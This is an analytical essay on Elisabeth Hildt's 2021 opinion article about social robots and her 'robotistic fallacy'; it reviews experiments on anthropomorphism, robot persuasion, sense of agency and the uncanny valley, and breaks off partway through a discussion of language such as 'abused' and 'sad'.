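# Elisabeth Hildt's "What Sort of Robots Do We Want to Interact With?" (2021)

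## The article and the inference it criticises

*What Sort of Robots Do We Want to Interact With?* is an opinion article about social robots and the research into how people respond to them. *Frontiers in Computer Science* published it on 5 July 2021 in a special issue on the "human" in human-AI interaction. Its author, Elisabeth Hildt, is an ethicist at the Illinois Institute of Technology in Chicago. Two years earlier she had written on whether consciousness matters in artificial intelligence, a question she returns to in this article. In about three pages, excluding references, she comments on other people's experiments and on what some of those researchers hope to build with the results. She presents no data of her own.

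Hildt argues that researchers have moved too quickly from the finding that people treat robots much as they treat one another to the view that engineers should design robots so that people treat them this way.

### Robots, interaction and anthropomorphism

A social robot is built to engage with people socially, for example by talking, gesturing or showing simulated emotion. Kismet, which Cynthia Breazeal built at the MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in the late 1990s, was one of the first. Cozmo, a playful, palm-sized robot, is a later commercial example. Hildt lists workplaces, healthcare, entertainment and education among the settings where people expect such robots to help. The term human-robot interaction (HRI) refers both to interaction between people and robots and to the research field that studies it. The field often takes human-human interaction (HHI) as its model.

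Anthropomorphism and humanlike design are easy to confuse. Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human properties, such as feelings or intentions, to something that is not human. The chapter *Social Robots and Society* treats it as a general human tendency that extends to parts of nature as well as to technologies. Humanlike design means giving a robot features that imitate people, such as a face, a torso or a conversational manner. The literature often uses "anthropomorphism" for both. *Examining the influence of the domestic social robot anthropomorphism*, a recent study of household robots, first defines anthropomorphism as imputing human characteristics to non-human things, then concludes in the next sentence that "robot anthropomorphism" means the intentional design of robots with such characteristics. *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction*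 (2026) proposes a separate word, "anthropomimesis", for what designers do. The distinction bears directly on Hildt's complaint because making a robot humanlike is a designer's choice, not part of the human tendency to anthropomorphise.

### The programme she criticises

Human-likeness has long been a central concern of social robotics, as *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* notes in its review of the field. Hildt focuses on a version of the idea based on neuroscience, and two papers represent it best.

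In *Robots As Intentional Agents*, Wiese, Metta and Wykowska (2017) begin by observing that people respond socially to whatever they perceive as having a mind. This perception is largely automatic. A humanlike face or a lifelike movement can trigger it within a few hundred milliseconds, even when the person knows that the object has no thoughts or feelings. Brain areas that normally handle other people then become active, and Wiese and colleagues expect people to feel more connected to the robot, be more inclined to empathy, and work better with it on shared tasks. In one experiment, participants followed a robot's gaze more strongly when they believed that its eye movements were intentional than when they believed that the movements were pre-programmed. Wiese and colleagues propose that neuroscientists identify a minimal set of features that reliably make a robot seem to have intentions,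 and that engineers build those features in.

Wiese and colleagues concentrate on humanoid robots partly because homes and workplaces fit human bodies. A machine with legs and hands can step over an obstacle, use the oven and work the light switches without any changes to the home. They accept that other shapes may suit narrower jobs better. They also devote a section to the drawbacks of making people see a mind in a robot. A robot whose looks fall near the boundary between human and machine (at around 63% of physical humanness, in the studies they review) is hard to categorise, and the effort can impair performance on a joint task. A user who reasons about a robot as if it were a person may also predict its behaviour wrongly. If it fails to pass an object because its gripper cannot hold it, the user may blame the failure on bad intentions. They therefore want robots that can also prompt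 people to think of them as machines, for example by explaining such a failure in words, and they leave open whether it is sometimes better not to evoke the impression of a mind at all.

In *Social Cognition in the Age of Human–Robot Interaction*, Henschel, Hortensius and Cross (2020) worry about a "social robotics winter", a period of disillusionment after robots fail to live up to the hype. In response, they propose studying people's brains as they interact with physically present robots over long periods, using portable imaging equipment that researchers can take into schools, hospitals and homes. The results should help developers "to maximise social engagement" beyond the first encounter. Hildt quotes their remark that robots that respond to and trigger emotions can lead users to form long-term social bonds with them. She reads this as a plan to use neuroscience to build robots that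 people are likely to respond to emotionally.

### The robotistic fallacy

Hildt's central objection takes up only a few lines. The reasoning behind such projects, she writes, "jumps too easily" from an empirical observation to a normative conclusion, and one could call the jump a robotistic fallacy. Set out in steps, the argument she has in mind runs as follows:

1. People tend to interact with social robots in ways similar to those in which they interact with people.
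2. Humanlike design strengthens this similarity.
3. Therefore HRI should resemble HHI, and designers should build robots that make it do so.

The first two steps are descriptive, and the third is a recommendation. To reach it, the argument needs a further premise, roughly that *it is desirable, all things considered, for people to interact with robots as they interact with people*. Someone who thinks the similarity is regrettable could accept both observations and conclude that designers should make robots look and sound less like people.

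This is an instance of a general gap that David Hume pointed out in 1740. He observed that writers on morals move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining how the second could follow from the first. Hildt cites no philosopher here, but her label recalls the "naturalistic fallacy", a term G. E. Moore coined in 1903 for attempts to define goodness in terms of natural properties. Later writers often stretch the term to cover any step from "is" to "ought".

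An argument with this kind of gap can still have a true conclusion, and the gap is often harmless. For example, the argument that road signs should use strong contrast because readers find pale grey lettering hard to make out also moves from a fact to a recommendation. Nobody objects, because everyone agrees that drivers should be able to read road signs. The criticism of robot design is persuasive only if the unstated premise about robots is more contestable than this one.

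The robot case is worse than the standard one in one respect. How people respond to robots depends partly on what designers have already done, which is part of the argument's own second step. A laboratory that tests a robot with a face and a friendly voice will tend to find more humanlike interaction than one that tests a mechanical arm. Hildt ends her article with the related point that humans "design, build and deploy robots" and so shape how people interact with them. To that extent, engineers produce the resemblance between HRI and HHI, and it cannot serve as a fixed fact about human nature that they must accommodate.

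### The reply she anticipates

Hildt considers one answer the researchers might give, which is that interaction resembling HHI is attractive because it is user-friendly, makes work with robots effective and helps society to accept them. This answer fills the gap, because if humanlike interaction has those advantages and designers ought to pursue them, the recommendation follows, provided that nothing weightier counts against it.

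Hildt responds that the claimed advantages are "essentially unproven" so far. She mentions the uncanny valley hypothesis, according to which a robot that looks too human becomes disturbing, and notes that most studies look at brief encounters in laboratories. She also responds that the reply relies on very narrow ideas of user-friendliness and social interaction. A robot can be easy to use because its user knows at once how to respond to it, and still be bad for that user, or for the user's relations with other people, over several years.

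The rest of the article mostly explains what the narrow ideas leave out, under three headings. On capabilities, Hildt argues that current robots only simulate human behaviour and have nothing comparable to a human mind, so a person who responds socially to a robot is not in an interpersonal relationship with it. On language, she doubts that words such as "abuse" or "sad" apply meaningfully to robots and asks for a terminology that does not interfere with how those words are used for humans. On influence, she asks which roles people want to give robots and how much persuasion they would accept from them, or rather from the people who build and deploy them. The worry about language predates her article. *Carving Up Participation* cites an earlier recommendation by Brian Duffy that researchers stop treating anthropomorphism as the solution to every problem and study it to find a language for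 human-machine interaction.

She closes the article by asking "What sort of robots do we want to engage with?" She does not answer the question or list traits that a good robot would have.

### Do the researchers commit it?

The charge of fallacy fits someone who argues from the resemblance alone, but Wiese and colleagues argue from acceptance, social connection and better joint performance, the advantages named in the reply that Hildt anticipates. Henschel and colleagues hope that society will gain "economical care, company, and coaching". Later work follows the same reasoning. *Context-Awareness and Biologically Inspired Behaviour Based on Attention Mechanisms* says the HRI community generally holds that modelling a robot's communication on human communication might have positive effects, and then tests whether viewers find such a robot more sociable.

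The two papers describe differences between HRI and HHI as well as similarities. According to Wiese and colleagues, watching a robot move can, under the right conditions, engage the brain's action-understanding areas as strongly as watching a person, but the areas people use to reason about others' thoughts and feelings respond less to robots. Henschel and colleagues also report this weaker response, and more activity in regions that specialise in recognising objects. Part of the case for humanlike design is that the resemblance is incomplete and that closing the gap would do some good. This argument may have faults, but it appeals to usefulness and does not derive an "ought" directly from an "is".

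Some researchers in the programme draw no design conclusion. Wykowska (2020), in *Social Robots to Test Flexibility of Human Social Cognition*, treats robots as scientific instruments for studying human social cognition. For that purpose, it is enough that people sometimes respond to a robot as they would to a person.

The remaining disagreement between Hildt and her opponents is about evidence and goals. The 2017 paper gives her some support on the evidence. Several of the findings it cites for the benefits of perceiving a mind do not involve robots: people cheat less when a pair of eyes is on display, and an electric shock hurts more when they believe someone gave it on purpose. The paper's examples of robots that comfort older people include Paro and AIBO, which imitate a seal and a dog, so their success does not show that a robot needs to resemble a person. Wiese and colleagues also concede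 that nobody had sufficiently investigated how existing robot models affect attitudes and performance.

The disagreement about goals is deeper, and it is clearest over acceptance. Wiese and colleagues report that older people are reluctant to have robots as companions themselves, although they see the benefit for others. They therefore want to find out which features would lead people to accept robots, and the features they look for work through a largely automatic response. Hildt objects to building robots with which people "cannot but interact in certain ways". If people accept a robot because its design triggers an automatic response, their acceptance is poor evidence that they would want the robot on reflection. Her opponents can answer that all good design exploits automatic responses, as a door handle does, and that they too want users to be able to switch to thinking of the robot as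 a machine. That answer is partly fair, but the designer still decides when the robot should seem to have a mind.

The other formulation of Hildt's charge holds up better here. In her introduction she connects the robotistic fallacy with the research's neglect of how people want to interact with robots and be influenced by them. A researcher can argue validly from usefulness without ever having asked about this. Others had come close to the point before her. Kewenig, Zhou and Fischer (2018), in a commentary on *Robots As Intentional Agents*, objected that brain measurements might show that a person ascribes intentions to a robot but could not explain why, and argued that researchers should also ask participants whether they think the robot has beliefs or goals. But they wanted to detect the doubts that keep people from accepting robots as companions, and they shared the aim of making robots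 appear more social. Collins (2019), in *Drawing parallels in human–other interactions*, wanted researchers to settle before an experiment whether the robot is to be a social partner or an advanced tool. Henschel and colleagues list as open questions whether robots need to count as social agents to be useful, and whether they might do best as plain tools in the care of older people. These questions are close to Hildt's, but they still concern what works.

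### Reception

In the special issue's editorial, *On the "Human" in Human-Artificial Intelligence Interaction*, Triberti, Durosini and colleagues (2021) devote a favourable paragraph to Hildt's article. They repeat her call for a broader perspective and agree that the social roles of robots deserve "a central importance" in their design, but they do not mention the robotistic fallacy. They also warn in their introduction that without an understanding of what makes people adopt AI, the technology is only "an invention in search of a market". This treats acceptance as the goal, an assumption Hildt questions. The editorial is not an independent assessment, because one of its five authors, Manuel Ruiz Galán, was the handling editor for her article.

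Searches of the web and of PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, turn up no independent citations of the article, only one in the editorial, though a full citation index might list some. By comparison, the paper by Henschel and colleagues has 148 citations in the Scopus database, according to its record at Western Sydney University. The phrase "robotistic fallacy" seems to occur only in the article that introduced it.

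The programme has continued and widened somewhat. Also in 2021, Emily Cross, one of the authors Hildt criticised, and Richard Ramsey argued in *Mind Meets Machine* for a framework that covers more than social cognition and allows for the variety of machines and for expectations skewed by the media. In *Neurocognitive features of human-robot and human-machine interaction*, Bossi, Ciardo and Mostafaoui (2024) still opened a collection of studies by complaining that robots do not engage people naturally and intuitively enough. They wrote that a crucial question is how far people spontaneously treat robots as agents with intentions.

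## Laboratory evidence that people treat robots like humans

Hildt accepts the first step of the argument she attacks, that people tend to interact with social robots much as they do with one another. She supports it with a few experiments. Three are worth examining closely because they measure different things: how people explain a robot's behaviour, how much control they feel when sharing a task with it, and how much it can influence them.

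### Explaining what a robot does

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. A chemist who uses the laws of physics to predict how a molecule will behave takes the *physical stance*. A driver who expects the car to slow down when she presses the brake takes the *design stance*, because she relies on what the car was built to do. Someone who takes the *intentional stance* ascribes beliefs, desires and intentions to the thing and predicts it will act on them. People can take this stance towards a machine because it gives good predictions, without believing the machine has a mind.

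Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019), in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, tested which of the last two stances people take towards iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot. In an online questionnaire, 106 Italian speakers looked at 34 scenarios, each made up of three photographs of iCub grasping, pointing or looking at something. Each scenario came with a mechanical explanation, which referred to something like calibration or a malfunction, and a mental one, which referred to something like curiosity or a desire. Participants moved a slider towards the explanation they found more plausible, on a scale from 0 (fully mechanical) to 100 (fully mental).

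The average score was 40.73, on the mechanical side. Averages for individual scenarios ranged from 10.07 to 78.16, but only nine of the 34 were above 50. Among the 89 people who had no experience with robots, 62 leaned towards mechanical explanations overall and 27 towards mental ones.

This is weak support for the claim that people treat robots like humans. Marchesi and colleagues set out to show only that people *sometimes* take the intentional stance towards a robot, and their main test compares the average score with 0, the score of someone who chose the extreme mechanical answer every time. The scale has no values below 0, so a modest number of mental answers is enough to pass the test. The study also has no human baseline. They tried to create one using photographs of a person, but participants found the task very strange, because people don't explain a person's movements by the calibration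 of motors. In an earlier experiment that they discuss, people explained a robot's behaviour and a person's in similar mental terms, though with less confidence for the robot. That experiment did not offer a direct choice between a mental and a mechanical explanation, so perhaps people readily use mental language for robots only until they are offered a mechanical alternative.

Eight of the nine scenarios that scored above the midpoint show one person with iCub, while only one of the 21 scenarios that show iCub alone scored above it. Marchesi and colleagues report no difference between social and solitary scenes, but they analysed which answers varied together, not average levels. The pattern in the averages suggests that the setting may matter as much as the robot, which was the same in every photograph. *The Intentional Stance Test-2* (Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska, 2021) presents a later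 version of the questionnaire, which starts from the observation that people also differ in how likely they are to take the intentional stance at all.

Hildt reports the 2019 result accurately, writing that people adopt the stance "at least sometimes", but her general summary a few lines later is stronger than this study supports.

### Sharing control with a robot

Ciardo, Beyer and colleagues (2020) provide better evidence in *Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces one’s own sense of agency*. The sense of agency is the feeling of controlling the outcome of one's action. Earlier work had shown that it drops when people believe another person could also act, even if they know they caused the outcome themselves. Ciardo and colleagues tested whether a robot has the same effect.

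Thirty people sat opposite the toy robot Cozmo, with a screen lying flat between them that showed a balloon inflating towards a pin. A player could stop the balloon by tapping a cube. Doing so lost them up to 60 points, but the longer they waited, the fewer points they lost. If the balloon burst, they lost between 80 and 100. In half the blocks of trials, Cozmo was in sleep mode and the participant played alone. In the other half, either of them could stop the balloon, and whoever did so lost the points. After each trial, the participant rated from 1 to 8 how much control they had felt over the number of points lost.

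When participants stopped the balloon themselves, they rated their control at 6.50 on average if playing alone and 6.23 if Cozmo was awake. They lost slightly fewer points with Cozmo awake, so worse results cannot explain their lower ratings.

In a second experiment, an air pump replaced the robot. Thirty new participants played with either a new pump or an old one that sometimes broke down, which spared them the loss. The ratings, 5.82 and 5.72, did not differ significantly. In the third experiment, each participant played with Cozmo on one day and with a person, whose face was hidden, on another. In data from 26 people, ratings fell from 6.58 alone to 6.28 with a partner, and did not differ significantly between robot and human partners. Ciardo and colleagues conclude that people lose some sense of control because they attribute intentions to the robot.

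The comparison with a human is a strength, and the effect appeared in two separate groups. But the effect is small, around 0.3 of a point on an eight-point scale, and a sample of 26 could easily miss a difference between robot and human. The conclusion about intentions is less secure than the effect itself. Participants learned that Cozmo had its own points, saw its name in a ranking of top scores, and heard that it was trying to improve. The old pump had no score and nothing to gain if the participant lost points. The difference between robot and pump could therefore come from playing against a competitor, and the instructions had already described the robot in terms of goals. Participants who rated Cozmo as more humanlike did not report a greater loss of control, which makes it harder to credit the effect to humanlike design.

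Later experiments on a related measure suggest that the response depends heavily on how people have previously interacted with the robot. People tend to perceive an action and its effect as closer together in time than they were. This effect, called temporal binding, can also occur when they watch someone else act. Pascolini, Bayliss and colleagues (*Observed non-humanoid robot actions induce vicarious agency when perceived as social actors*) had 32 participants watch Cozmo or the experimenter press a key, then reproduce the interval between the keypress and a tone. Binding occurred for the robot but was weaker than for the human. In their second experiment, binding was stronger in people who had first played a social game with Cozmo than in those who had handled it as a mechanism. Navare, Ciardo and colleagues (*When performing actions with robots, attribution of intentionality affects the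 sense of joint agency*, 2024) likewise found, using iCub, that a shared sense of agency depends on whether people see the robot as intentional. Bossi and colleagues review another group's finding that people followed the gaze of the humanoid robot NAO more when they believed it could see the target than when they believed it could not.

Hildt cites the balloon experiment as one more similarity between human-robot and human-human interaction. She would have done better to present it as a similarity that designers have reason to avoid. Ciardo and colleagues warn that a reduced sense of control could do harm in robot-assisted hospital care. People in a crowd are less likely to step in during an emergency, partly because each feels less responsible, and a robot in the room might have the same effect. Ciardo and colleagues recommend that robots in such settings be able to detect an emergency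 and act on it themselves.

### Persuasion by robots

The experiment Hildt discusses at greatest length comes from *It Would Make Me Happy if You Used My Guess*, in which Saunderson and Nejat (2019) asked 200 people to estimate how many jelly beans were in a jar. Two NAO robots, named Leia and Luke, each suggested a different number and tried to persuade the participant, using strategies drawn from a set of ten. Saunderson and Nejat measured how far the robots influenced the person's estimate.

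U of T Engineering, the University of Toronto faculty where the two researchers worked, described several of the strategies. A critical robot told the participant, "You would be an idiot if you didn't take my guess". A friendly one said please and thank you. The logical robot cited its computer vision system and pointed repeatedly at the jar as if counting. The emotional robot clutched its hands to its chest and said, "It would make me happy if you used my guess". Shane Saunderson, who ran the study, had expected the logical strategy to work best, but the emotional one did slightly better. Some participants responded to the emotional robot with "oohs" and "awws".

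The published conclusion is only that emotional and logical strategies "had a higher potential for persuasive influence" and deserved more research. With 200 people spread over ten strategies, each strategy got only a modest test, and any number mentioned before a guess may pull the guess towards it. A follow-up, Saunderson and Nejat's *Investigating Strategies for Robot Persuasion in Social Human–Robot Interaction* (2022), dealt with the second problem by having one robot use emotion or logic while the other behaved neutrally. Emotion was significantly more influential than both logic and the neutral behaviour. People in business, engineering and the physical sciences moved closer to the robots' suggestions than people in the life sciences and humanities, so a technical background did not make people less susceptible.

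The jelly-bean experiments show that a robot's emotional appeal can work. Neither included a human persuader, so they don't show whether the same words from a person would have worked better, worse or for other reasons.

Saunderson and Nejat's 2021 study, *Persuasive robots should avoid authority*, bears more directly on the comparison, and its results count against the premise. A robot tried to change people's answers in difficult attention and memory tasks. According to U of T Engineering's *Humanoid robots that behave with less authority are more persuasive*, the study used the humanoid robot Pepper and 32 volunteers. For some volunteers, Pepper was the experimenter. For others, Saunderson was the experimenter and Pepper helped. Pepper also offered money for right answers in one round and imposed financial penalties for wrong ones in another.

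Pepper persuaded people more as a peer than as an authority, and more with rewards than with penalties. Saunderson and Nejat note that the first result is contrary to what research on human interaction would predict. They suggest that people may not regard a robot as a legitimate authority, may find its behaviour domineering, or may feel that it threatens their autonomy. However, Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* reports that most people in the authority group were following Pepper's hints by the end. A sample of 32 is also small for a comparison between groups. Still, the result is an exception to the general claim that people treat robots like humans.

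### Who is persuading whom

Hildt calls the jelly-bean experiment interesting and asks whether anyone can realistically make a robot happy by accepting its guess. Her main argument is that the people behind the robot, not the robot itself, are attempting to change someone's behaviour. In such cases, she suggests considering the type of influence, its initiator, the intentions behind the interaction, and its consequences. She does not work through these considerations, but her question about happiness shows how they would apply.

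The *type of influence* is an emotional appeal that gives no reason to think the number is right. The logical line at least has the form of evidence, although the two robots offered different numbers and could not both be correct. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (2026) adds that the reference to a computer vision system seems to remind the participant that the speaker is a machine, whereas the emotional line implies that the robot has feelings which the participant can affect. (Whether such a line deceives people is a separate question.)

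The *initiator* is the research team, which wrote the sentence and programmed the gesture. In some experiments, a person also controls what the robot says during the session. In *Persuasion, pride and prejudice* (2026), which examines how students resist a robot's incorrect solution to a mathematics problem, a human operator chose the robot's lines from a prepared set. Responsibility is harder to trace when a robot runs on a language model, because there may be no person who chose the particular sentence. Vonschallen, Finsler and colleagues (2025) have piloted a method for studying how such robots persuade. Hildt's point still holds for these robots, because somebody chose the model, its instructions and the purpose of the conversation.

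The Toronto team's *intentions* were to compare strategies, with care work in mind. In Scientific American's *To Better Persuade a Human, a Robot Should Use This Trick*, Saunderson describes care workers who have to spend ten or twenty minutes persuading residents to eat a meal or take their medication. A shop could use the same line to sell an extended warranty. The *consequences* also depend on where the line is used. A wrong guess about jelly beans does no harm, but in a care home the line might persuade someone to take a drug they need, or override a refusal they had good reason to make.

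An observer can judge only the first of the four considerations from the robot's behaviour. The other three require knowledge of the people behind the robot, which an experiment that varies the wording and measures the shift in people's guesses does not provide. This is the most useful point in Hildt's discussion of influence, because it explains why a successful persuasion study cannot by itself justify a persuasive robot.

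Hildt also compares emotional robots with commercials and with nudging, which means arranging a choice to favour one option while leaving the others open. The comparison is apt when it comes to who is behind the persuasion, since everyone knows that a talking animal in a cereal advertisement works for the cereal company. But it understates how differently an emotional robot persuades, because the robot makes a personal request, face to face and in the first person. A nudge such as putting fruit at eye level makes no such request, and viewers do not normally feel that refusing the cereal would disappoint the animal. Designers also increasingly have ways to strengthen people's bond with robots. *Designing Persuasive Social Robots for Health Behavior Change* (2026), a systematic review, reports that robots in nine of the studies it covers (24%) used relational behaviour to create a sense of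 connection alongside their persuasion.

### Are the benefits unproven?

If people sometimes respond to robots socially, designers might still want to encourage this for the benefits that Hildt called "essentially unproven".

Within three months of Hildt's article, Eileen Roesler, Dietrich Manzey and Linda Onnasch published *A meta-analysis on the effectiveness of anthropomorphism in human-robot interaction* in *Science Robotics*. They statistically pooled the results of 78 earlier studies with around 6,000 participants and found that humanlike design had a medium-sized positive effect overall. Most of the studies measured how people perceived the robot. Roesler and colleagues found no positive effect on perceived safety, empathy or task performance. The benefits were consistent for robots in social settings but varied in other fields.

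So Hildt's phrase was too sweeping, because there was already a good deal of evidence that humanlike features make a favourable impression, particularly in the social uses she writes about. She was largely right about effective interaction, since there was no sign in the pooled evidence that people perform tasks better with a more humanlike robot. The meta-analysis also tests something slightly different from what she disputes. It compares robots with more and fewer humanlike features, and a face can improve the impression a robot makes without making the whole interaction resemble one between people.

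The roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed the uncanny valley in 1970. He expected people to like robots more as the robots became more humanlike, with a sharp drop only just short of full resemblance. Research on the effect had long been inconsistent, partly because many experiments used one or two robots or computer-generated figures.

*Understanding the Uncanny* (Strait, Floerke and colleagues, 2017) used a wider range. The researchers showed 72 people photographs of 60 robots and humans for 12 seconds each, asked how eerie each one was, and let them press a button to remove a picture. They found a clear uncanny valley. Mismatched features, such as a lifelike head on a mechanical body, provoked more aversion than did uncertainty about whether the figure was a robot or a person. Designers should therefore be able to avoid the worst of this aversion by making a robot consistently mechanical.

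Machines can now talk about themselves at length, so what they say, as well as how they look, can put them in the uncanny valley. In an experiment with 193 Korean students, *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* tested how much of an inner life a counselling program should claim. Each student had one text-based session with a counsellor called Cure, shown as either a photograph of a woman or a faceless device. Cure gave information as plain fact, recounted a hurtful experience that someone else had told it about, or described the experience and the painful feelings as its own.

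With the faceless device, intimacy ratings rose from 3.25 on a seven-point scale when Cure disclosed nothing to 4.21 when it relayed someone else's experience, then fell when it claimed to have such feelings itself. Trust moved in the same direction. With the woman's photograph, ratings generally rose as disclosure deepened. Averaged over all levels of disclosure, the photograph did not significantly increase intimacy or trust, and students judged the faceless counsellor more authentic.

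Cure was a scripted chat window, and students answered by pressing prepared buttons, so the result may not carry over to a physical robot. Jang and colleagues also removed 21 suspicious responses, all from the group that saw the faceless device with moderate disclosure, where the peak lies. They had reason to, since the responses arrived in a burst and differed from the rest before the session began, but the peak needs replication. If it holds, making a machine more humanlike in one respect can help or hurt depending on how humanlike it is in others, so designers can't simply aim for more resemblance.

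A more basic difficulty with asking whether people treat a robot as a person is that the same person's responses can change during an interaction. *Tracking Anthropomorphizing Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction* (2021), by the linguist Kerstin Fischer, presents a method she developed for following these responses moment by moment. In her case study, responses varied both between participants and within each participant. A person might respond to the robot as if to another human at one moment and to its machine-like properties the next. Pascolini and colleagues cite similar findings from 2008 by Fussell and colleagues, in which people described a robot's behaviour in mental terms and then denied that it had a mind.

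The average iCub score of 40.73 hides this switching. Individual answers clustered towards the two ends of the scale, so people were choosing one kind of explanation or the other in each scenario, rather than regarding the robot as somewhat less than half-minded. On this evidence, the premise should be reworded to say that people have social responses available for robots and use them when something in the situation calls for them. That is a weaker foundation for a design programme than a settled tendency would be.

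### What a short session can establish

Laboratory experiments are good at isolating causes. Only a controlled comparison could show that a sleepy toy robot changes people's sense of control when it wakes up, or that an emotional plea works better than a neutral one. Experiments also reveal responses that people would not report, or would be embarrassed to report, if asked about robots.

The weakness of these studies is that nearly all the participants were meeting the robot for the first time. Of the people who judged iCub's behaviour from photographs alone, 84% were completely unfamiliar with robots. The others gave somewhat more mechanical answers, averaging 36.69 against 41.50. The difference was not significant, but there were only 17 people in this group, so the study does not show whether mental explanations fade with experience. Strait and colleagues went beyond their data when they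 suggested that more experience was unlikely to remove the uncanny valley. They reasoned that existing attitudes to robots did not predict aversion in their experiment, but they had measured opinions in a single session and had not given anyone more experience.

Prior contact with a robot probably affects how people respond to it. If one social game can change how people perceive Cozmo's actions, as Pascolini and colleagues found, then weeks of shared routine, breakdowns and repetition could change that perception much more, in either direction. Hildt expects interaction outside the laboratory to be "much messier and more complex" than in the experiments. The persuasion studies also don't test whether people would let a robot try to persuade them again, because a participant who yields to one over jelly beans leaves it behind when the session ends.

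## Robot minds, language and deception

None of these experiments can show whether a robot has a mind that would make a social response to it appropriate. Hildt writes that current robots have no capabilities "in any way comparable" to human sentience, consciousness or mind, and she therefore denies that people have interpersonal relationships with them. She accepts that the intentional stance may help people explain what a robot does, but people can learn little from its success about the robot's capabilities or the quality of the interaction. She therefore asks what happens when people wrongly attribute emotions or responsibility to robots, and how simulated company might affect relations between people.

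### Ability and feeling

Her claim covers both robots' abilities and whether they feel anything. Their abilities have changed a great deal since 2021. Many of the robots in the experiments she discusses followed a script, whereas a robot that runs on a language model can hold an open-ended conversation, reason through a problem and explain its answer. *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction* contrasts ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that picked out keywords, with ChatGPT and Gemini, which resemble human thought and behaviour much more closely, and suggests that a similar contrast may hold between robots. If "mind" refers to abilities like these, Hildt's phrase "in any way comparable" is out of date.

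Whether robots are sentient, meaning able to feel, remains disputed, and improvements in how they converse do not settle the question. A language model learns from text in which people often describe their feelings, so it would talk fluently about feelings whether or not it had any.

Hildt (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, had already explained how a robot might be conscious in a different sense from a person. She uses the philosopher Ned Block's distinction between phenomenal consciousness, which is what it is like to be in a mental state, and access consciousness, which is the availability of that state for reasoning and guiding behaviour. Because people could know a machine's consciousness only from the outside, unlike their own, she recommends defining it from a third-person perspective and concentrating on access. She cites one proposal with two criteria, that information is available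 throughout a system and that the system can monitor its own processing. Engineers could test a robot for both, and a robot that passed would be conscious in this defined sense, though whether it felt anything would still be an open question. Hildt suggests that future robots might have moral status under a separate concept of "robothood", based on their own capabilities.

The strongest reply to Hildt's denial of robot feelings comes from the philosopher John Danaher, who defends a view he calls ethical behaviourism in *Robot Betrayal*. He argues that behaviour is the best evidence anyone has of another's mind, and that facts about biology or brains do not override it. For example, he knows his feelings for his partner directly, but she can judge them only by what he says and does. Some people who lack much of the usual brain tissue behave like anyone else, and nobody treats their feelings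 as fake. Danaher concludes that people are justified in treating a robot as a friend if it consistently and completely behaves like one. His claim is about evidence, and he leaves open what minds are made of.

His argument does little to undermine Hildt's claims about the robots of 2021, because he sets a demanding standard. Painted eyes alone are no evidence that a robot can see; it would also have to do something like follow a person around the room with its gaze or describe their clothes. A robot that says a guess about jelly beans would make it happy, but shows no other sign of caring, falls far short. Robots with much richer behaviour are harder for her to dismiss. But she has a reason to discount what language models say about feelings, because the way they learn could explain it even if they feel nothing, whereas a dog's whimper has no similar alternative explanation. This weakens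 the evidence for feelings without proving that they are absent. Hildt can fairly say that nobody has good grounds to credit today's robots with humanlike feelings, but that is a more modest claim than her flat denial.

Writers also disagree about whether a relationship requires feelings on both sides. *AI and the coming mental health zombie apocalypse*, an opinion piece about chatbots as therapists, argues that its concerns about them would disappear if AI became conscious in a humanlike way, because therapy would again involve two conscious parties. Others think behaviour is enough. In *Knowledge Isn't Power*, Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) report an argument by Meacham and Studley that people do not insist that a nurse's feelings match her kindness, as long as she keeps behaving kindly.

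A nurse and a patient can affect each other. Berzuk and colleagues point out that people expect this mutual vulnerability, but a robot can influence its user without being open to influence in the same way. Hildt calls this problem the "absence of equal level interaction". This part of her argument does not depend on whether robots are sentient, because even a conscious companion would not be its user's equal if a company could rewrite its affections.

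Hildt's view of robots is closer to her opponents' than it first appears. *Three Responses to Anthropomorphism in Social Robotics* (Coeckelbergh, 2021) describes "naïve instrumentalism", the view that robots are merely tools and anyone who sees a person in them is mistaken. Some who hold this view, and Wiese and colleagues are near them, conclude that designers should exploit the mistake, as a stage magician would, when this makes the robot more useful. Others, and Hildt is near them, conclude that designers should avoid it. At the opposite extreme, "uncritical posthumanism" welcomes robots as quasi-persons and denies that science alone can determine what they are. Coeckelbergh rejects both extremes. He calls instrumentalism "naïve" because it overlooks what technology does besides serving as a tool. Hildt does not overlook this, since she asks which social roles robots should have and how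 they might change relationships between people.

### "Abused", "killed" and "sad"

Hildt also objects to the language of some experiments. In *Exploring the abuse of robots* (2008), Bartneck and Hu adapted Stanley Milgram's obedience study, in which an experimenter told people to give someone what they believed were electric shocks. Bartneck and Hu replaced the victim with a Lego robot. As the voltage rose towards 450, it produced protests such as "the shocks are hurting me" (quoted in Improbable Research's *Abusing robots*, 2013). Although the participants worried about the robot and sympathised with it, all twenty went up to the maximum voltage, compared with 65% in Milgram's study.

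Bartneck and Hu also studied people who had to destroy a small crawling robot with a hammer. How intelligent the robot seemed significantly affected how destructively they behaved, but practical and methodological problems compromised the data. Bartneck and Hu could only speculate whether participants had seen the robot as "sort of alive".

Connolly and colleagues (2020) studied how to prompt people to step in when someone mistreats a robot. Hildt mistakenly lists this among studies that asked participants to damage or destroy robots. She also quotes a 2020 IEEE Spectrum article on whether robots can keep people from abusing other robots: "Poor Cozmo. Simulated feelings are still feelings!" She calls this line "clearly misleading", even if it is meant ironically.

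Hildt's complaint about words such as "abused", "killed" and "sad" matters most when the wording could affect an experiment's result. If an experimenter tells someone to "kill" a robot rather than break it, any hesitation may come partly from the word. "Abuse" is also a questionable word for what participants did in these experiments, since they were following instructions.

She considers two defences. The first is that such words are metaphors. People use such metaphors all the time, and Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, give the example of inflation "eating up our earnings", which nobody takes literally. But a listener may well take "it's in pain" literally when a robot has a face and cries out.

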